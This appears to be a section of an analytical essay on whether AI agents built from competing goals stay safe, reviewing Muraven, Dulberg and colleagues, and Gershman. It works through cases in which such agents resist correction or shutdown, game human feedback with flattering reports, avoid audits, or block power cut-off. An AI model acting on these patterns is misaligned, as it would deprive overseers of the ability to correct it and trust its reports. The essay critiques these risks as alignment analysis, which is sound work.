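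The first reply seems right about the main weakness. Agents that restrain each other protect people only if some of the agents want to protect them, or if people remain powerful enough to defend themselves.

### One bad goal among ten

How much harm one bad goal can do depends on how the agent combines its goals. Suppose an agent adds up the values of ten goals. Nine of them can contribute at most 1 each, but because of a design mistake, the tenth adds 0.01 for every unit of some product, without limit. The first 100 units are worth as much as one other goal at its maximum. But 900 units are worth as much as all nine, so if the agent has to choose, it will give up all nine to make 1,000 units.

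Adding more good goals only raises the threshold. With 99 of them, the agent would need more than 9,900 units, which a person working by hand may not be able to make but an agent that runs a factory could. Changing how the tenth goal counts makes a bigger difference.

| Value of the tenth goal | Value of 1,000 units | Units needed to outweigh the other nine goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per unit | 10 | More than 900 |
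| 0.1 times the square root of the units | 3.2 | More than 8,100 |
| 0.01 per unit, up to a maximum of 1 | 1 | No number is enough |

Set-point goals have such a maximum built in. *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs*, a post from the SatisfIA project, describes another kind of bounded goal, in which an agent aims for a target expected value of some quantity instead of maximising it. In the simplest version, the target applies only to the average, so an even chance of 0 or 200 units would satisfy a target of 100.

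A maximum limits the harm only by the agent's own measure. Suppose one of the nine good goals is keeping patients safe, and its current value is 0.9. If the agent let this value drop to zero to raise the tenth goal from 0 to 1, its total would improve by 0.1, but the patients would be in serious danger.

The agent could multiply the ten values instead of adding them, so that a zero on safety makes the product zero. But a badly described goal can then distort the agent's choices in a different way. If the tenth goal's value is 0.1 and hard to increase, raising it to 0.2 would double the product, so the agent would accept losing almost half the value of any other goal to do so.

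Enforced switching limits how long the agent works on each goal, but not how much it values that goal. If each of ten goals gets one hour in ten, the agent can't spend longer on any of them, however much its units are worth. But it could use a goal's hour to start a machine that keeps making units during the other nine hours, much as the agent with 100 paperclips could leave a copy to build its fortress. Muraven expects conflict and fatigue to correct a misspecified goal in the long run, but they would only interrupt the agent, which would later return to the same misspecified goal.

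A bad goal can also block a good one without growing. *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* describes a simulated agent with three goals, each to reach a different green circle, and a mild aversion to a red circle. Reaching a green circle satisfies that goal for a while, so the agent keeps moving between the three. If the aversion is made strong enough, the agent never reaches the top green circle again. The goal of reaching that circle remains, but the other goals don't correct the excessive aversion that blocks it.

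Competition also can't protect something that none of the goals represents. If the designer forgets about patients' privacy, an agent with ten well-balanced goals will neglect it just as an agent with one goal would. The agent's mistakes about different goals may not be independent either. If it judges its progress on all ten by what people tell it, it can appear to improve on all ten by persuading people to give more favorable reports. Muraven recommends several kinds of feedback for abstract goals, such as other people's reactions and visible changes in the environment, which would make this harder.

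### Where human restraint comes from

Muraven's main evidence is that people rarely pursue one goal without limit. Goal conflict could explain this, but so could a lack of opportunity. A farmer who wants only more land still has to sleep, runs out of money, and has neighbours who can sue.

These explanations make different predictions about people who gain power. If conflict between goals is what restrains people, a ruler whom nobody can remove should behave about as moderately as anyone else. Many such rulers haven't, although this may be partly because power attracts unusual people. Muraven mentions a dictator who jails opponents and convinces himself that this is good for society. That dictator may also value family dinners, art and sleep. Having many goals keeps him from being obsessed with one, but it doesn't stop him from jailing his opponents.

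Muraven notes that even severely addicted people still look for company, and he takes this as a sign that no goal takes over completely. But other goals can survive without restraining the addiction much. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) cites a 1985 study of people who used heroin daily. They used about $36 worth a day and paid for it through organised work, often in the heroin trade. They could still plan, but much of their planning went into supporting the addiction.

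Muraven's own account relies in several places on pressure from other people. He says that people who fail to balance their goals receive treatment, that society disapproves of using drugs to alter one's feedback, and that society has to restrain agents with harmful goals. If much of people's restraint comes from this outside pressure, an AI agent that copied only their goals would lack much of that restraint.

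Some of the conflict between goals comes from human limits. Muraven begins from the observation that an agent can do only one thing at a time. A program, however, can run as ten copies, each working on a different goal. The copies would still compete for money and space, and some goals would still contradict each other. But the goals would no longer compete for time, so they would hold each other back less as the agent gained resources.

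Researchers could test this by giving the same competing goals to agents with progressively more resources and less supervision. If the agents remained moderate, that would be good evidence for Muraven's explanation.

### Agents made of separate needs

The closest existing experiments test whether competing goals help an agent learn. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) put agents in a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. An agent could see only the nine squares around it. It had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. Each level fell by 0.004 per step, so an agent that stayed in one corner would replenish one level while the other three ran down. Each agent had to learn within a single life of 30,000 steps.

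The researchers compared two designs. The single agent had one network, and its reward was the fall in a combined drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. The modular agent had four networks, or modules, each with a reward based on only one level. Each module valued every possible move, and the agent chose the move with the highest total. If the food module valued left at 3 and right at 0, and the water module valued left at 1 and right at 5, the totals would be 4 for left and 5 for right, so the agent would go right.

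The comparison was fair in some respects. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The researchers also chose the discount factor that suited the single agent best and used it for both.

Learning agents usually need a period of random moves to find out what their surroundings offer. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this period from one step to 10,000. The single agent improved with longer periods, whereas the modular agent did as well as the best single agents, or better, after only one random step. The researchers attribute this to conflict between the modules, which makes the agent explore. When the water module determines where the agent goes, the agent reaches places the food module wouldn't have led it to, and the food module learns from them.

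In a second test, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20 halfway through the agent's life. Neither design had encountered such a high value. In 50 runs of each design, the modular agents kept the other three levels steady, while the single agents lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

The reward formula may explain much of this difference. The single agent used the version of Keramati and Gutkin's drive in which one large deviation makes the others count for less, while each module's drive was the square of one deviation. Suppose three levels are each one unit too low and the fourth is at its set point. The single agent gets a reward of about 0.32 for restoring one of the three. If the fourth level is stuck at 20, which is 15 too high, it gets only about 0.002 for the same improvement. The module for the restored level gets 1 in both cases. A single agent that summed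 the squared deviations wouldn't have this problem, but the comparison didn't include one.

In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg and colleagues extended the work by comparing the two designs in a variety of environments. The modular agents again explored without an added source of randomness and coped better when the environment changed. They also kept regulating their levels well as the number of needs grew. Further analysis suggested that they benefited from the extra exploration and from representing their surroundings more efficiently.

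Researchers have since mostly developed this as a theory of how agents regulate several needs. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) discusses a modular design in which each network learned a distinct behavior from its own reward. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the 2023 agents as an extension of homeostatic learning in which independent sub-agents compete to select actions.

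These results support the claim that competing goals can make an agent more adaptable, but they provide little evidence about safety because every module had a sensible need with a set point. A direct test would give one module a faulty reward. In the 2022 design, a module whose reward was 20 times too large would probably determine the agent's action in most disagreements, because the agent adds up the modules' values. Giving each module one vote would prevent this, but then an urgent need would count no more than a mild one.

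### Correcting the agent after training

*Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* predicts that changing or removing a goal after training would probably cause the whole system to fail catastrophically. Muraven reasons that an agent's complex behaviour comes from the interaction of its original goals, so removing one would disturb the rest. He considers this a strength because it makes the agent resistant to change from inside or outside.

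Making an agent's goals hard to change would be a strength if the goals were right. A thief couldn't easily turn a hospital robot into a burglar, and the robot couldn't talk itself out of caring about patients. But if the developers discovered that the robot's desire for competence had led it to hoard equipment, they would have to put up with the hoarding, risk breaking the robot by trying to change its goals, or train a new one. Muraven also says that every agent may need its own safety tests because training can turn out differently each time, so the developers would have to test the replacement from the beginning.

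The agent might also have reason to resist correction, because the balance that is supposed to stop a bad goal from taking over can also stop the goal of accepting correction from prevailing when it matters. Suppose the agent has ten goals, each worth at most 1 and all fully satisfied, and one of them is to accept correction. The developers want to remove one of the others. If the agent refuses, it loses 1 for failing to accept correction. If it agrees, it loses 1 from the removed goal, plus whatever the change takes from the remaining eight. If each of those loses 0.1, the agent would lose 1.8 by agreeing, so it refuses. If Muraven is right about catastrophic failure, it could lose as much as 9 by agreeing.

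Muraven's design allows some ethical rules to override everything else, and accepting correction could be one of them. But other goals can't moderate such a rule, so the engineer has to get it right. Muraven warns that an agent with too strong a rule against hurting people might be unable to give an injection. A rule about correction would also have to specify whose corrections count, or the thief could use it too. The hospital could keep some control outside the robot's goals, such as the ability to cut its power, although a capable agent might anticipate this and try to prevent it.

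Muraven offers no experiment to support the prediction of catastrophic failure. The 2022 study by Dulberg and colleagues is weak evidence against it, because their modular agents kept regulating three needs after the fourth stopped providing reward. In that design, developers could remove a need by leaving its values out of the total, though the researchers didn't test this. But these needs were separate from the start. The prediction is more plausible for an agent like the one in Muraven's later post, whose adult goals grow out of conflicts between its early ones.

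The later post is also more optimistic that people could intervene. It suggests they would have time to do so if an agent overemphasised one goal, perhaps with the help of a therapist for artificial agents. The therapist might change how the agent balances its goals without removing any, but this would work only if the agent cooperated or couldn't refuse.

### Letting an agent choose its own goals

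Muraven's agents develop new goals to reduce conflict. Gershman proposes a different reason for an agent to adopt a goal, which is that it expects to do better than it currently predicts. In *Subjective functions*, the agent picks a goal and receives a reward of 1 only when it reaches that goal. A subjective function is a rule for scoring possible goals that depends on the agent's own state. Gershman's main example is expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the surprises the agent will experience on the way to the goal. Most of the terms in this sum cancel, which leaves

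score = V − V̂

Here V is the discounted reward the agent would really get by pursuing the goal, and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of it.

Suppose the storeroom robot can practise a familiar route (V = 0.9, V̂ = 0.9), a new route (0.6 and 0.2) or an impossible one (0 and 0). The scores are 0, 0.4 and 0, so it practises the new route. As the robot learns, its estimate for that route rises to 0.6 and the score falls to zero, so it tries something else. An agent that maximised V would repeat the familiar route forever, much as GPT-5 kept brewing one potion.

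A robot that lost interest in every route it had mastered would be of little use to a hospital. Gershman therefore also describes a mixed score:

mixed score = αV + (1 − α)(V − V̂)

With α at 0.2, the familiar route scores 0.18 and the new route scores 0.44. The new route's score drops to 0.12 once the robot has mastered it, and the robot goes back to the familiar route.

Some findings about people fit this idea. In one experiment that Gershman describes, young children could take a pencil within easy reach or jump for a higher one. Most took the easy pencil when an adult asked them to fetch one, but they tended to jump when the adult asked them to play. In other studies, people preferred tasks in which they were improving. Gershman supports the theory with these findings, which were already known, and says new experiments are needed to test whether it can predict people's choices.

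The proposal is not yet a practical algorithm. An agent that knew V would already have an accurate estimate, so a real agent has to learn to predict its own surprises without knowing V. Gershman also leaves open how well the method would work with very many possible goals.

Gershman addresses one safety problem, that an agent might cheat by declaring everything rewarding. This wouldn't help, because the agent would come to expect the rewards and they would stop being surprising. But the formula creates a different problem when an agent overestimates its own performance. If a robot believes it delivers the right medicine 95 percent of the time and the true figure is 80 percent, the score for checking is −0.15, so the robot has a reason to avoid an audit. Gershman uses the same reasoning to explain why some people at risk of Huntington's disease avoid genetic testing.

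The score also doesn't measure whether a goal is worth pursuing. If the robot could learn to open the locked drug cupboard, with a V of 0.8 and a V̂ of 0.1, this goal would score 0.7 and rank above the new route. Lower scores for mastered goals would keep the robot from repeating one thing forever, but they would also push it toward things it has never done, so somebody would have to restrict the goals it may choose from.

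A higher-level goal could determine which lower ones matter, as in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*. But the agent in that paper learned all its lower priorities from one goal, survival. A mistake in the top goal would distort every priority learned from it, and there would be no independent goal to counteract the error. This weakens Muraven's claim that engineers need to specify only the top goals. Top goals are also hard to write down. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* draws on moral philosophy and the psychology of motivation to argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify.

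Liu and colleagues suggest that a future version could have several high-level values, such as self-preservation and human well-being. This would restore some of the competition that Muraven wants, but valuing self-preservation would also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off, even when people needed to correct it.
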